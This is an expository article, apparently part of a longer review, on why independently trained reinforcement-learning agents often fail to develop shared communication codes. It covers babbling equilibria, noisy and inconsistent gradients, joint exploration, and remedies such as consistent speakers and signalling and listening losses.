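Cope and Schoots ran small experiments with a differentiable channel, so their results show little about whether separate learners would find a code. Cross-play scores are also an imperfect measure of communication. Agents may communicate perfectly with the partners they trained with and still score low in cross-play. Even a high score doesn't require communication, since listeners that always open the left door earn 0.6 with any speaker.

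### From missing grounding to an unused channel

Lin and colleagues use the lack of grounding to explain why separate learners so often ignore their channel. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The channel gives agents nothing grounded to associate their symbols with.
2. Different agents therefore treat the symbols differently.
3. This makes exploration hard, because agents are very unlikely to stumble on a consistent code and get rewarded for it.
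4. The learning signals are largely inconsistent, and random messages add noise to them.
5. Agents therefore often fail to use the channel, and the problem gets worse with longer tasks, more possible messages and more agents.

The relabelling symmetry shows that the starting point is sound for a free discrete channel, but it establishes only that agents have no reason to prefer one code over another. They could still settle on one, just as drivers agree on a side of the road without having a reason to prefer left or right. The argument therefore depends on the claims about exploration and learning signals, which need separate evidence.

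Lin and colleagues also use "grounding" in both senses. They describe the problem as the lack of a common grounding, which sounds like missing agreement, but they cite Harnad, who was concerned with the link between symbols and the world. Their remedy supplies that link by training each agent separately to compress what it sees into a message from which it could reconstruct the original. They say agents need not use the same symbols for the same things, though listeners still have to learn how to respond to each speaker. If this works, separate learners may need a speaker with a stable code rather than a vocabulary they share from the start.

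### Can success come before meaning?

Lewis's account suggests a deeper objection, that agreement on meaning may result from successful coordination rather than having to come before it. Philosophers had already seen that the first language could not have begun with an agreement, because people would have needed a language to make one. Bertrand Russell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mocked the idea of a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" deciding what to call a cow.

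Lewis avoids this problem by relying on precedent. If two people who want to meet happen to go to the same place, each has a reason to go there next time, even if the first meeting was luck. After enough successes, they have a convention. In the two-door game, a few lucky rounds in which "a" went with the left door could be enough to start a code. Experiments with people support this. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups quickly developed shared signals without explicit agreement, although they were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

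However, reinforcement learners are in a weaker position than Lewis's people. A person may treat one success as a good reason to repeat a choice, while a policy-gradient speaker only becomes slightly more likely to repeat its message. Many successes are also misleading. If the listener always opens the left door, the speaker gets the same reward whether it sends "a" or "b".

Precedents can be ambiguous too. Lewis points out that any new situation resembles past ones in countless ways, and people can follow precedent only because they tend to notice the same resemblances. Artificial agents may detect different ones. Under one training goal, some of Cope and Schoots's agents used their symbols to mark time steps instead of observations. A small change to the first layer of the network determined which kind of code they learned. A shared design can steer agents towards the same kind of code,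 but it did not make them use the same symbols, and agents of both kinds failed to communicate with agents they had not trained with.

A lack of prior meaning cannot by itself explain why a channel goes unused, because every first code began without prior meaning. A full explanation must also cover why these learners so often fail to turn lucky successes into a precedent.

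## Why can agents settle on ignoring every message?

A lucky success often doesn't lead to communication because ignoring the channel can also be stable. If the speaker in the two-door game picks its letters at random, the listener does best to ignore them. If the listener ignores them, the speaker earns the same whichever letter it sends. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, which is what economists mean by an equilibrium. They call this one a babbling equilibrium.

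### Babbling in economics

In Crawford and Sobel's model of conflicting interests, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), babbling is the case in which all states fall into a single range, so the message carries no information. When speaker and listener share the same interests, a fully revealing equilibrium also exists, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, but babbling remains an equilibrium.

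Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, whose employer initially thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. The employer gains 1 from giving a high-ability Sally the demanding job, 3 from giving a low-ability Sally the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If it ignores what she says, it does better to give her the undemanding job, with an average gain of 1.5 against 0.5. Sally then loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to her ability, and if she does, the employer has no reason to start listening.

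Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language, but untrained agents have no language to fall back on.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run with an unused channel has converged correctly, but to the wrong equilibrium. He thinks the remedy is something that favours a better equilibrium, not a larger channel. However, whether learners stay in a babbling equilibrium depends on what happens when one agent's behaviour departs slightly from babbling, so the equilibrium's existence alone does not show that they will.

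### What each agent learns from the other

Let p(s) be the probability of state s, μ(m|s) the speaker's policy and π(a|m) the listener's. The expected reward is

J = Σₛ Σₘ Σₐ p(s) μ(m|s) π(a|m) R(s, a).

For the speaker, the value of sending m in state s is

U(s, m) = Σₐ π(a|m) R(s, a).

Suppose the speaker stores one adjustable number ψ(s, m) for each state and message, and turns these into probabilities in the usual way (a softmax). The policy gradient is then

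∂J/∂ψ(s, m) = p(s) μ(m|s) [U(s, m) − Ū(s)],

where Ū(s) is the average value of the messages it sends in that state. If the listener ignores messages, π(a|m) is the same for every m. All messages then have the same value, the bracket is zero, and the speaker has no reason on average to change anything.

For the listener, the value of action a after message m, weighted by how often m arrives, is

V(m, a) = Σₛ p(s) μ(m|s) R(s, a).

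If the speaker's messages do not depend on the state, μ(m|s) is just μ(m), and it comes out of the sum:

V(m, a) = μ(m) Σₛ p(s) R(s, a).

The message now affects only the size of the values, not which action is best. The listener still learns, but it learns to take the same action after every message. In the two-door game, it learns to open the left door.

These are averages over many episodes. Individual updates also contain noise, which can push either agent in any direction.

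### Equal odds

Suppose for a moment that the prize is equally likely to be behind either door. The speaker sends the matching letter ("a" for left, "b" for right) with probability 1/2 + ε, and the listener follows the letter with probability 1/2 + δ. They find the prize if both match or both mismatch, so their success rate is

(1/2 + ε)(1/2 + δ) + (1/2 − ε)(1/2 − δ) = 1/2 + 2εδ.

When both leans are zero, neither agent gains by changing alone. But if both lean the same way, even slightly, each gains by leaning further. The slope of the payoff is 2δ for the speaker and 2ε for the listener, so the leans reinforce each other. If they start out in conflict, the larger lean reverses the smaller one, unless they are exactly equal in size. Mathematicians call the point where both leans are zero a saddle, because the payoff is flat there but rises in some directions and falls in others.

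So with equal odds, learners should eventually leave the babbling equilibrium, but they may do so slowly. If both leans are 0.01, the success rate is only 0.0002 above chance.

### Unequal odds

With the original odds of 0.6 and 0.4, the listener has a default that beats guessing, and this changes the result. Let the speaker send the matching letter with probability q in each state. After a "b", the listener should open the right door only if

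0.4q > 0.6(1 − q), which means q > 0.6.

| Speaker's q | Probability of right after "b" | Reward from following letters | Listener's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Always left |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Always left |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Either |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 | Follow the letters |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Follow the letters |

At q = 0.55, the letters carry information, since a "b" makes the right door more likely. But the left door is still the better choice after either letter, so the information doesn't help the listener. This remains true down to q = 0.4, below which the opposite code becomes useful.

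Sally's employer faces a similar threshold even though she is equally likely to have high or low ability, because it gains more from one correct choice than from the other. It should act on her claim of high ability only if the probability that she tells the truth exceeds 0.75. Both thresholds arise because one action is clearly best when there is no message.

The slopes show how the agents would move. Let ℓₐ and ℓ_b be the probabilities that the listener opens the left door after "a" and after "b". Then

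∂J/∂ℓₐ = q − 0.4,  ∂J/∂ℓ_b = 0.6 − q,  ∂J/∂q = ℓₐ − ℓ_b.

At q = 0.51, the first two slopes are 0.11 and 0.09. The listener becomes more likely to open the left door after either letter, only slightly faster after "a". This small difference gives the speaker a reason to raise q, but the difference disappears once the listener always opens the left door.

The outcome therefore depends on timing. Suppose the listener starts undecided, the speaker starts at q = 0.51, and all three probabilities follow these slopes at the same rate. When q reaches 0.6, the listener opens the left door with probability 0.78 after "a" and 0.64 after "b", so it can still change its responses, and a code forms. But if the listener already opens the left door 95% of the time after either letter, it reaches "always left" when q is only about 0.513, and learning then stops, on average.

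### The general argument, and what entropy bonuses do

Eccles and colleagues argue in general terms that if the task without messages has a single, deterministic best policy, the listener should ignore any messages that are close enough to random. Babbling can therefore be stable even when one agent makes weak use of the channel, which might seem to give the other something to learn from.

Suppose a task involves one choice, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the default action's expected reward is at least g higher than that of any other action. A message then has to shift at least g/2 of the listener's probability from some states to others before another action can be better. In the two-door game, the margin is 0.2, so a "b" has to raise the probability of the right door by 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5.

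When the probabilities are more uneven, ignoring messages is correct over a wider range of q, but communication is also less valuable. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, q must exceed 0.9 before using the messages is better than ignoring them, and a perfect code adds only 0.1 to the reward.

Eccles and colleagues add that a common aid to exploration makes the problem worse. Researchers often reward agents for acting unpredictably, so that they don't settle too early. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) gives the modified objective of agent i as

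r̂ᵢ(π) = rᵢ(π) + τ H(πᵢ).

H is the entropy of the agent's policy, which is highest when all its actions are equally likely, and τ is the weight of the bonus. If the listener ignores the letters, the speaker gets the same reward whichever one it sends, so only the bonus affects what it learns, and the bonus pushes q back to 0.5.

A small bonus disrupts communication only when the listener has almost stopped responding to messages. With τ = 0.01, for example, the speaker will keep q at 0.6 if the listener opens the left door just 0.4 percentage points more often after "a" than after "b".

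An entropy bonus also discourages one way out of babbling, because it pushes the speaker towards using both letters equally. A speaker that rarely uses "b" can give it a meaning more easily than one that uses both letters often. The listener should open the right-hand door after "b" if the speaker sends it more than 1.5 times as often when the prize is on the right as when it is on the left. Sending "b" in 2% of right-hand rounds and 1% of left-hand rounds is enough, while 51% and 49% is not. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms similarly finds that babbling is unstable when all speakers send the same signal, because a few newcomers can start using the other one. However, the listener gets few chances to learn what a rare letter means.

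A bonus for the listener can have the opposite effect. It makes the listener occasionally open the right door, and more often after the letter that slightly favours it. In the two-door game, babbling is stable if both agents have a bonus weight of 0.01. At 0.05 it is unstable, even though the babbling listener opens the right door in only about 2% of rounds. At 0.5 it is stable again, because both agents act too randomly for a code to form. The warning from Eccles and colleagues concerns bonuses on the channel and should not be extended to all exploration.

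### When the argument fails

The argument depends on a clear default, so it fails when the states are equally likely and equally important. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple form of reinforcement learning in which agents choose by drawing coloured balls from urns. After each success, they add another ball of the colour they drew. With two equally likely states, these agents reach a perfect code with probability one.

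A rare state can also matter enough that no single action is best without a message. Skyrms gives the example of predators, which may seldom appear but are dangerous to ignore. In the two-door game, raising the reward for finding a prize on the right to 1.5 would make both doors equally good without a message.

Even with a clear default, enough experimentation by the listener can make babbling unstable. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, studied populations of senders and receivers in which more successful strategies spread. Without experimentation, the babbling equilibria in a game with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 form a line from q = 0.4 to q = 0.6, and populations that start near it can end up there. Nothing favours one point on the line over another, so small forces can determine the outcome.

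Hofbauer and Huttegger then let a small share of each population switch strategies at random. The line shrinks to a single point. If p is the probability of the likelier state, this point is stable when

(receivers' rate) / (senders' rate) < 2(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p + 2p²).

At p = 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.15, so babbling is stable only if receivers experiment less than about a sixth as often as senders. If both experiment equally often, babbling is stable only when p exceeds about 0.79. If receivers experiment at least twice as often as senders, babbling is never stable. Babbling is therefore fairly easy to escape in the two-door game. However, these results describe average changes in large populations, and two neural networks learning from samples may behave differently.

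Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested several standard learning rules, including PPO, on small signalling games. The rules reliably converged to strict equilibria, in which any player who changes strategy alone does worse, but not to non-strict ones. Both perfect codes in the two-door game are strict, but babbling in a cheap-talk game never is, because the speaker does equally well with any message. Taken alone, this result seems to make babbling even less likely.

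Learners may still fail to find a code. The convergence theorem of Sahitaj and colleagues applies to learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium, and untrained agents may not. The non-strict equilibrium they tested also differs from babbling, because its messages reveal part of the sender's information. Even if learners never settle on one babbling policy, they can go on ignoring messages, because the speaker's letters can drift while the listener keeps opening the left door.

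Eccles and colleagues' condition also needs a qualification. A single best default protects babbling only if it beats the alternatives by a clear margin, and there may be no such margin when the listener can adjust its action by any amount. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that learns by Q-learning and a receiver that chooses any number as its estimate of the state. Both lose reward according to the square of the receiver's error. Without information, the receiver's single best choice is the average state, but any informative message changes that average and therefore the best choice.

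When interests were aligned, the sender learned to communicate even if its messages carried no information at first. In the baseline version, every stable outcome achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication. Because the sender kept experimenting, the receiver had to allow for the chance that any message was random, which could prevent a perfect code. The receiver had a large advantage over an ordinary learner because it knew the sender's current policy and always responded optimally.

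When the agents' interests conflicted, the sender's messages kept changing. In simulations, both sides still earned more than in the best equilibrium of the original game. This counts against Garrido-Merchán's claim that an informative code cannot survive training unless it is an equilibrium.

The landmark task is more like this game than the two-door game, because the listener can stop almost anywhere and earns more the closer it gets to the target. If one symbol became slightly more common for one landmark, a listener that heard it would earn more by stopping slightly off the middle, toward that landmark. The threshold argument is also weak for one of the tasks used by Eccles and colleagues, where two agents each see a digit and the listener has to name the sum. Without a message, the listener has no strong default because ten answers are about equally likely, yet their agents still failed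 to communicate without extra help. Babbling is an equilibrium in both tasks, but its stability cannot explain why learners remain there.

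## Why are the learning signals inconsistent while a code is forming?

Whether agents leave a babbling equilibrium depends on how their average reward changes with their policies, but they never observe that average. They learn from single episodes, and many of these move their policies away from a code even when it would increase their average reward.

Lin and colleagues call the gradients that separate learners receive "largely inconsistent". Lowe and colleagues suspected that inconsistent gradients were a main reason for the failures in their 2017 landmark task. Neither paper measured the gradients, but simple calculations show how large the problem can be.

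### Good messages that fail

A good message earns no reward if the listener misreads it. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and the listener slightly favours the code in which "a" means left, following it 51% of the time. When the prize is on the left, "a" succeeds 51% of the time and "b" 49%. The speaker should therefore send "a", but only 51% of its updates push it towards "a", and the other 49% push it towards "b".

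The difference in success is 0.02. If the speaker tries each letter n times, the standard error of the difference it observes is about √(2 × 0.25 / n), where 0.25 is the variance of a single success or failure at nearly even odds. The standard error shrinks to the size of the difference when

√(2 × 0.25 / n) = 0.02, which gives n = 0.5 / 0.0004 = 1,250.

Even after 1,250 trials of each letter, the wrong letter would look better about 16% of the time.

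| Probability that the listener follows the letter | Difference in success | Trials of each letter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 1,250 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 2 |

The number of trials needed to distinguish the learning signal from noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square of how strongly a message shifts the listener's choice of action. Noise therefore disrupts learning most at the start, before the agents have the beginnings of a shared code.

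*Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting a baseline, the expected reward, makes the updates less variable without changing their average. In this example, a baseline of 0.5 halves the variance, so the speaker needs half as many trials. But a baseline that depends only on what the speaker knows cannot correct for which door the listener happens to open.

Researchers can remove that noise if they can access the listener's probabilities. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), several speakers see different views and send messages to a listener, which answers a multiple-choice question. The training procedure scores each set of messages by the probability that the listener assigns to the correct answer. In the two-door game, this score would be 0.51 for "a" and 0.49 for "b" every time, so one trial of each letter would reveal the difference. Separate learners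 don't have this score because they only see whether the listener succeeded.

### Random letters as noise for the listener

The listener has a similar problem. If the speaker sends letters at random, the prize is equally likely to be on the left after either letter. But in a sample of 100 rounds, 50 with each letter, the share of left-hand prizes after "a" will differ by chance from the share after "b". This difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A listener that responds to it learns a rule that will not hold in the next 100 rounds, a mistake it could not make without a channel.

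Lin and colleagues argue that random messages make learning harder in this way, but their results provide little evidence for it. In a task where three agents search a grid for a goal, agents that learned messages by reinforcement took 184.8 steps on average, compared with 169.0 for agents without a channel. Each average had a 95% confidence interval of about 25 steps on either side, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In another task, where agents named each other's pictures, the average reward was slightly higher with the channel than without it.

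In *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) analyse the noise that messages add in a different setting. Their agents send messages only during training, and only to each other's critics, not to the policies that choose actions. Each sender draws its message at random from a distribution that depends on what it has observed and done.

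If the receiver can recover this information from the message, the critic's estimate is correct on average:

Q(h, a) = E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, m) ].

The left side is the estimate of a centralised critic that sees every agent's history and action. The right side is the estimate of agent i's own critic, averaged over the messages m it might receive. For example, if the centralised critic values an action at 0.5, the agent's own critic might value it at 0.4 after one message and 0.6 after another. The average update is the same, but the individual updates vary more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the variance of the policy gradient is at least as high as in centralised training without messages, and they prove a similar result for noisy messages. They also cite earlier work showing that centralised training has at least as much variance as separate training without messages.

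Their remedy combines a baseline that accounts for received messages with a term that keeps each policy close to what its critic recommends. They tested it on four battle maps from the video game StarCraft and two traffic simulations. For independent PPO with messages between critics, it reduced the spread of gradient sizes across training runs by 32% to 98%. Without the remedy, this version of independent PPO had a higher spread than MAPPO, which is PPO with a centralised critic, in only three of the six tasks, although a second method with messages exceeded MAPPO in five.

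These results support the general claim that messages can add variance, but they show little about agents that have not yet found a code. The main theorem assumes that receivers can already decode the messages, and the policies never have to act on those messages.

### A partner that keeps changing

The listener is also learning while the speaker collects its trials, but the figure of 1,250 trials is based on a listener that stays the same. If the letters are equally likely and so are the prize positions, the speaker needs about 5,000 rounds to try each letter 1,250 times with the prize on the left.

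Suppose the listener uses the simplest policy-gradient rule with a step size of 0.01. While the letters are still nearly random, each update moves the listener's probability of opening the left door after the letter it received up or down by about 0.0006. These steps form a random walk, so over 5,000 rounds the listener's response to each letter typically drifts by about 0.03, three times the lean the speaker was trying to detect. The early trials may then favour one code and the later ones the other.

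A step size of 0.001 would reduce the typical drift to about 0.003, but both agents would learn ten times more slowly. When the doors are equally likely, chance drift can also help by giving both agents their first lean towards the same code. In that case, drift delays a code but does not prevent one from forming.

Many deep learning methods store past episodes and train on them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. When an agent's partner is also learning, the stored episodes show how the partner used to behave. Foerster and colleagues turned replay off for RIAL, their system in which no gradients pass between agents, because a learning partner can make old experience "obsolete and misleading". They found this change essential for good performance.

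A critic that sees every agent's actions avoids part of the problem. If the left door hides the prize, opening it earns a reward of 1 whatever policy led the listener to open it. Lowe and colleagues give this as a main motivation for MADDPG. In the landmark task, MADDPG did equally well when each agent estimated its partner's policy from the partner's observations and actions, even though the speaker's estimate of the listener was quite inaccurate. Future rewards still depend on what the partner will do next, so the critic's estimates also have to change as the partner learns.

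Another option is to slow the agents down. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), both agents learn from rewards alone, and the speaker is penalized if its policy moves too far from a separate target version. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reports that changing how fast the speaker learns relative to the listener significantly changes the properties of the resulting code. *SCALE-COMM* (2026), which concerns robots that share traffic information, still lists changing partners as a cause of unstable codes.

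### Rewards that cancel out

In some games, the speaker's learning signal is zero on average until the listener responds to messages. Foerster and colleagues show this with a game in which a speaker sees a random bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. The listener sees another random bit s₂ and chooses an action a₂, which is either 1 or 2. Both agents receive

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂).

The reward is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd, so the listener needs to know s₁ to choose correctly. If the listener acts at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the speaker sends. A Q-learning speaker that already expects a reward of 0 then has an average error of

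E[ΔQ(s₁, m)] = Q(s₁, m) − E[r] = 0 − 0 = 0

for both messages. Every episode still pays 1 or −1, so the speaker keeps adjusting its estimates, but the adjustments cancel out.

A correction passed back through the channel does not have to cancel. In DIAL, the system by Foerster and colleagues in which errors pass between agents, the average gradient for the speaker's weights θ is

E[ (Q(s₂, m, a₂) − r) × ∂Q(s₂, m, a₂)/∂m × ∂m(s₁)/∂θ ].

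The three factors are the listener's error, how its estimate changes with the message, and how the message changes with the speaker's weights. The first two depend on what the listener saw and did, which the speaker cannot determine from its reward.

For example, suppose the message m is a real number, currently 0, and s₁ is 0. The untrained listener's estimate happens to be 0.1m when s₂ + a₂ is even and −0.1m when it is odd.

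- If s₂ + a₂ is even, the reward is 1 and the listener's estimate of 0 is too low. Raising m would raise the estimate.
- If s₂ + a₂ is odd, the reward is −1 and the estimate is too high. Raising m would lower the estimate.

In both cases, the speaker should raise m if s₁ is 0 and lower it if s₁ is 1. The speaker therefore learns to send different numbers for the two values of s₁, and it learns as much from failures as from successes.

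This depends on how the listener's estimate responds to the message. If the estimate doesn't respond, the speaker gets no correction. If it is 0.1m whatever the listener sees and does, the corrections cancel again. A network with random initial weights will probably respond at least slightly in a useful way, but it might not.

Foerster and colleagues used the example to explain a harder game with the same kind of reward, in which two agents each see a coloured digit and can exchange only one bit. DIAL did much better than RIAL, whose reward fluctuated. In another game, the agents sent one bit per step and had to name each other's digit at the end. RIAL failed to learn this game, while DIAL with shared parameters reached optimal performance.

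Learning from rewards alone did work in one of their tasks. It is based on a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time, can communicate only through a light switch, and have to say when everyone has been there. With three prisoners, even RIAL agents with separate networks found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, these agents did no better than agents without a channel, and separate DIAL agents did about as well as RIAL agents that shared parameters. The cancellation therefore occurs only in particular games and stages of learning.

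### What a differentiable channel assumes

RIAL's error concerns only the message the speaker sent, whereas DIAL's correction has a separate value for each component of the message, showing which way to change it. The correction also reduces the need to try other messages and wait for the listener to respond well by chance.

The training procedure, however, needs access to both agents' networks, and its real-valued messages can carry far more information than a single bit. DIAL adds noise to the messages, which pushes them towards two extremes, so that rounding them to 0 or 1 later loses little information. Foerster and colleagues found this noise essential.

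Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, compared the two kinds of training directly. A speaker described an image with up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a listener had to pick it out from 128 images. When the speaker was trained with real-valued messages, success fell by up to 20% after the researchers switched to discrete symbols. They therefore used a method that sends discrete symbols but calculates the correction as if the symbols were real-valued.

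This correction is biased, but after 400 updates it was less than 90 degrees from the true gradient more than 99% of the time. Speakers that learned through REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates and learned less effective codes, though they did better when messages were one symbol long. Havrylov and Titov suggest that an unbiased signal mattered more than a less noisy one in this easy case. Their listener had an easier job than the one in the two-door game because it learned directly from the correct answers.

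More recent work removes the bias. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends a channel in which the sender adds a random number to its signal and rounds the result to a discrete message. The receiver converts the message back to a real number and subtracts the same random number. This gives the original signal plus independent noise, so the correction can pass back unchanged. But the sender and receiver need synchronised random-number generators, and the receiver's error still has to reach the sender. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) similarly passes gradients between language-model agents through the internal representations they exchange.

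A speaker that adjusts its messages using a derivative can still fail to learn a code. The DDPG speaker that kept repeating one symbol in the landmark task had a derivative, but it came from a critic that received only the speaker's own observations and actions. With MADDPG's centralised critic, the speaker learned to name the target.

### A speaker that sticks to its code

If a random and changing speaker confuses the listener, a speaker with a fixed code should solve much of the problem, even if the code is arbitrary. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) tested this idea in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*.

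In most of their tasks, a listener moves around a 5 × 5 grid of coloured blocks. The speaker sees a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks, and describes it once at the start with up to 20 symbols from a vocabulary of 15. The listener then carries out the whole task. Some tasks have more than one mission, so the listener may also have to paint the blocks or bring them to a drop zone. The task in an easier matching game is to decide whether two objects have the same colour and shape.

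The researchers first trained each agent alone on all the tasks, with the goal in view. The listener therefore already knew how to collect and paint blocks, and only had to learn what the messages meant. The researchers then compared several speakers:

- An ordinary policy-gradient speaker.
- A policy-gradient speaker with less random choices.
- A speaker with a fixed code, which gives each goal its own random sequence of symbols and never changes it.
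- A consistent speaker, which compares its internal representation of the goal with its representations of possible messages and builds the closest match symbol by symbol.

The consistent speaker gives the same description in the same situation even before training. Training moves the message's representation closer to the goal's when the reward is better than expected, and further away, with half the weight, when the reward is worse. The experiments also included a version of this speaker that never learned.

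| Task | Possible goals | Policy gradient | Less random policy gradient | Fixed random code | Consistent, untrained | Consistent, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching objects | 40 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Collect, 3 colours | 3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Collect, 8 colours | 8 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Collect, 8 colours and 3 numbers | 24 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.99–1.00 |
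| 2 missions, 3 colours and 3 numbers | 18 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.90–0.95 |
| 3 missions, 3 colours and 3 numbers | 27 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.85–0.93 |

Each score is the share of tasks the agents solved in 500 new worlds, averaged over three training runs. The ranges in the last column cover two versions of the network that reads the messages.

With 24 possible goals, agents solved only 26% of tasks using policy gradient but all of them using the fixed random code. The listener didn't know what the fixed code meant at first, but could learn it from rewards because each message always went with the same goal. This is strong evidence that a listener can learn a code without agreeing on its meaning beforehand, and that the speaker's instability was a large part of the problem.

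The comparison doesn't show how much of that instability came from random choices and how much from drift, because a fixed code removes both. Making the policy-gradient speaker less random raised its score with 24 goals from 0.26 to 0.42, so random choices probably account for some of the instability. A fixed code is also unambiguous from the start. The untrained consistent speaker never changed its code either, but it scored only 0.28, perhaps because its messages for different goals were similar or identical.

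Consistency was not enough once the listener had to handle two missions, and the fixed code's score fell to 0.35. There were only 18 possible goals, so the number of messages to learn cannot explain the drop. A likelier reason is that the random code has no reusable parts, so learning the message for "collect two red blocks" does not help the listener with "paint two red blocks". Bogin and colleagues think a larger listener with more training would probably memorise the code anyway.

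The trained consistent speaker still scored between 0.85 and 0.93 with three missions, even though its code could change during training. Its symbols also kept their meanings across messages better than those of the fixed random code. On Bogin and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each concept has its own symbol, the trained speaker scored between 0.29 and 0.62 in collecting tasks, while the fixed random code scored between 0.09 and 0.17. A speaker can therefore keep learning without confusing the listener if its early messages are consistent enough for the listener to start learning from them.

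## Why does trial and error seldom find a shared code?

Noisy rewards and a changing partner slow down agents that have begun to communicate. Starting to communicate is also hard, because neither the speaker nor the listener is rewarded until both try matching behaviours at the same time. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem.

### Two changes at once

A lone agent can explore by trying an unusual action and keeping it if it increases its reward. This doesn't work for a code. In the two-door game, a babbling pair earns 0.6 and would earn 1.0 if both agents switched to the same code. But an agent that switches alone gains nothing, so it will not discover the better outcome by experimenting on its own.

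Agents are rarely rewarded for communicating, because rewards come only when the speaker's signals already match the listener's interpretation. Each misreading also discourages the speaker. Foerster and colleagues described this problem in 2016, and *Learning Translations* (2024) calls it a chicken-and-egg problem.

A rough calculation shows how rare these rewards can be. The agents of Foerster and colleagues choose at random 5% of the time. Suppose two such agents play the two-door game and otherwise always choose "a" and the left door. The speaker then sends "b" in 2.5% of rounds, and the listener opens the right door in 2.5% of rounds. The prize is on the right in 40% of rounds, so a "b" leads to a prize on the right in

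0.4 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.00025

of them, or one round in 4,000. The listener finds a prize on the right 39 times as often after an "a". Even the rare success with "b" teaches the speaker nothing, because both letters succeed equally often when the prize is on the right.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) leaves the speaker's policy unchanged when the listener picks the wrong object, so a failed round does not make the speaker less likely to reuse its word. The listener learns the word by seeing which object the speaker meant. Agents that learn only from a shared reward never see the intended object.

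### Getting one side to start alone

Eccles and colleagues tried to make each agent use the channel before its partner gave it a reason to. They added one training goal for the speaker and another for the listener. Each agent can calculate its goal from its own experience, so training stays decentralised.

The speaker's goal is based on the mutual information between its message m and its history x:

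I(m, x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

H is entropy, so the mutual information is high if the speaker uses all its messages about equally often overall but is predictable in any particular situation.

Maximising this quantity directly worked badly. Eccles and colleagues suspect that it traps the speaker in its early choices. A speaker that almost always sends "a" in some situation cannot switch gradually to "b" without becoming at least as unpredictable as a coin toss, which has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. They therefore gave H(m | x) a target instead of pushing it towards zero. In the form that their algorithm uses, the speaker minimises

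L_signalling = −H(m) + λ [H(m | x) − H_target]²,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The target is usually about half the highest possible entropy. With 20 messages that is about 1.5, which leaves the speaker room to change its mind. In the two-door game, half the maximum would mean sending the preferred letter for each door about 89% of the time. This is well above the 60% at which the listener should start following the letters, although with only two letters the speaker could not easily switch codes later.

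The listener minimises

L_listening = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|.

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the listener takes action a given its full history x, and x′ is the same history without the messages. The listener also learns π̄, an estimate of how it would act if it did not know the messages. The loss is lowest when the messages change its behaviour most. In the two-door game, a listener that always opens the left door scores 0, while one that follows two equally common letters scores −1. Eccles and colleagues also tried removing only the latest message, but this did not help.

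Neither the speaker's goal nor the listener's depends on the reward. A speaker can do well on its goal by reporting something useless, and a listener by using the opposite of the speaker's code. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies that do well on these goals earn little reward. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to find a useful code once the agents had begun to use the channel.

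### Adding two digits

The first test was the digit-summing task, where the listener must add the speaker's digit to its own. The speaker can send one of 20 messages, and the listener chooses among 19 answers. Both get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They learn separately with REINFORCE.

During training, the researchers measured how much each agent could gain from the channel:

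P_listener = R(best listener for the current speaker) − R(best listener without a channel)

P_speaker = R(best speaker for the current listener) − R(random speaker with the current listener)

R is the average reward. In the two-door game, if the speaker has a perfect code and the listener always opens the left door, P_listener is 0.4 and P_speaker is 0. The listener can raise the reward by learning the code, but the speaker would earn the same reward if it dropped the code.

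Without either goal, P_speaker and P_listener stayed low throughout training, and the agents earned 0.1, the same as they could earn without communicating. The listening goal raised P_speaker first and P_listener later, and the signalling goal did the reverse. The joint exploration account predicts this, because each goal makes one agent act first, which gives the other something to learn from.

| Extra training goal | Digit summing: successful runs | Digit summing: reward in successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward in all runs |
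|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.22 |
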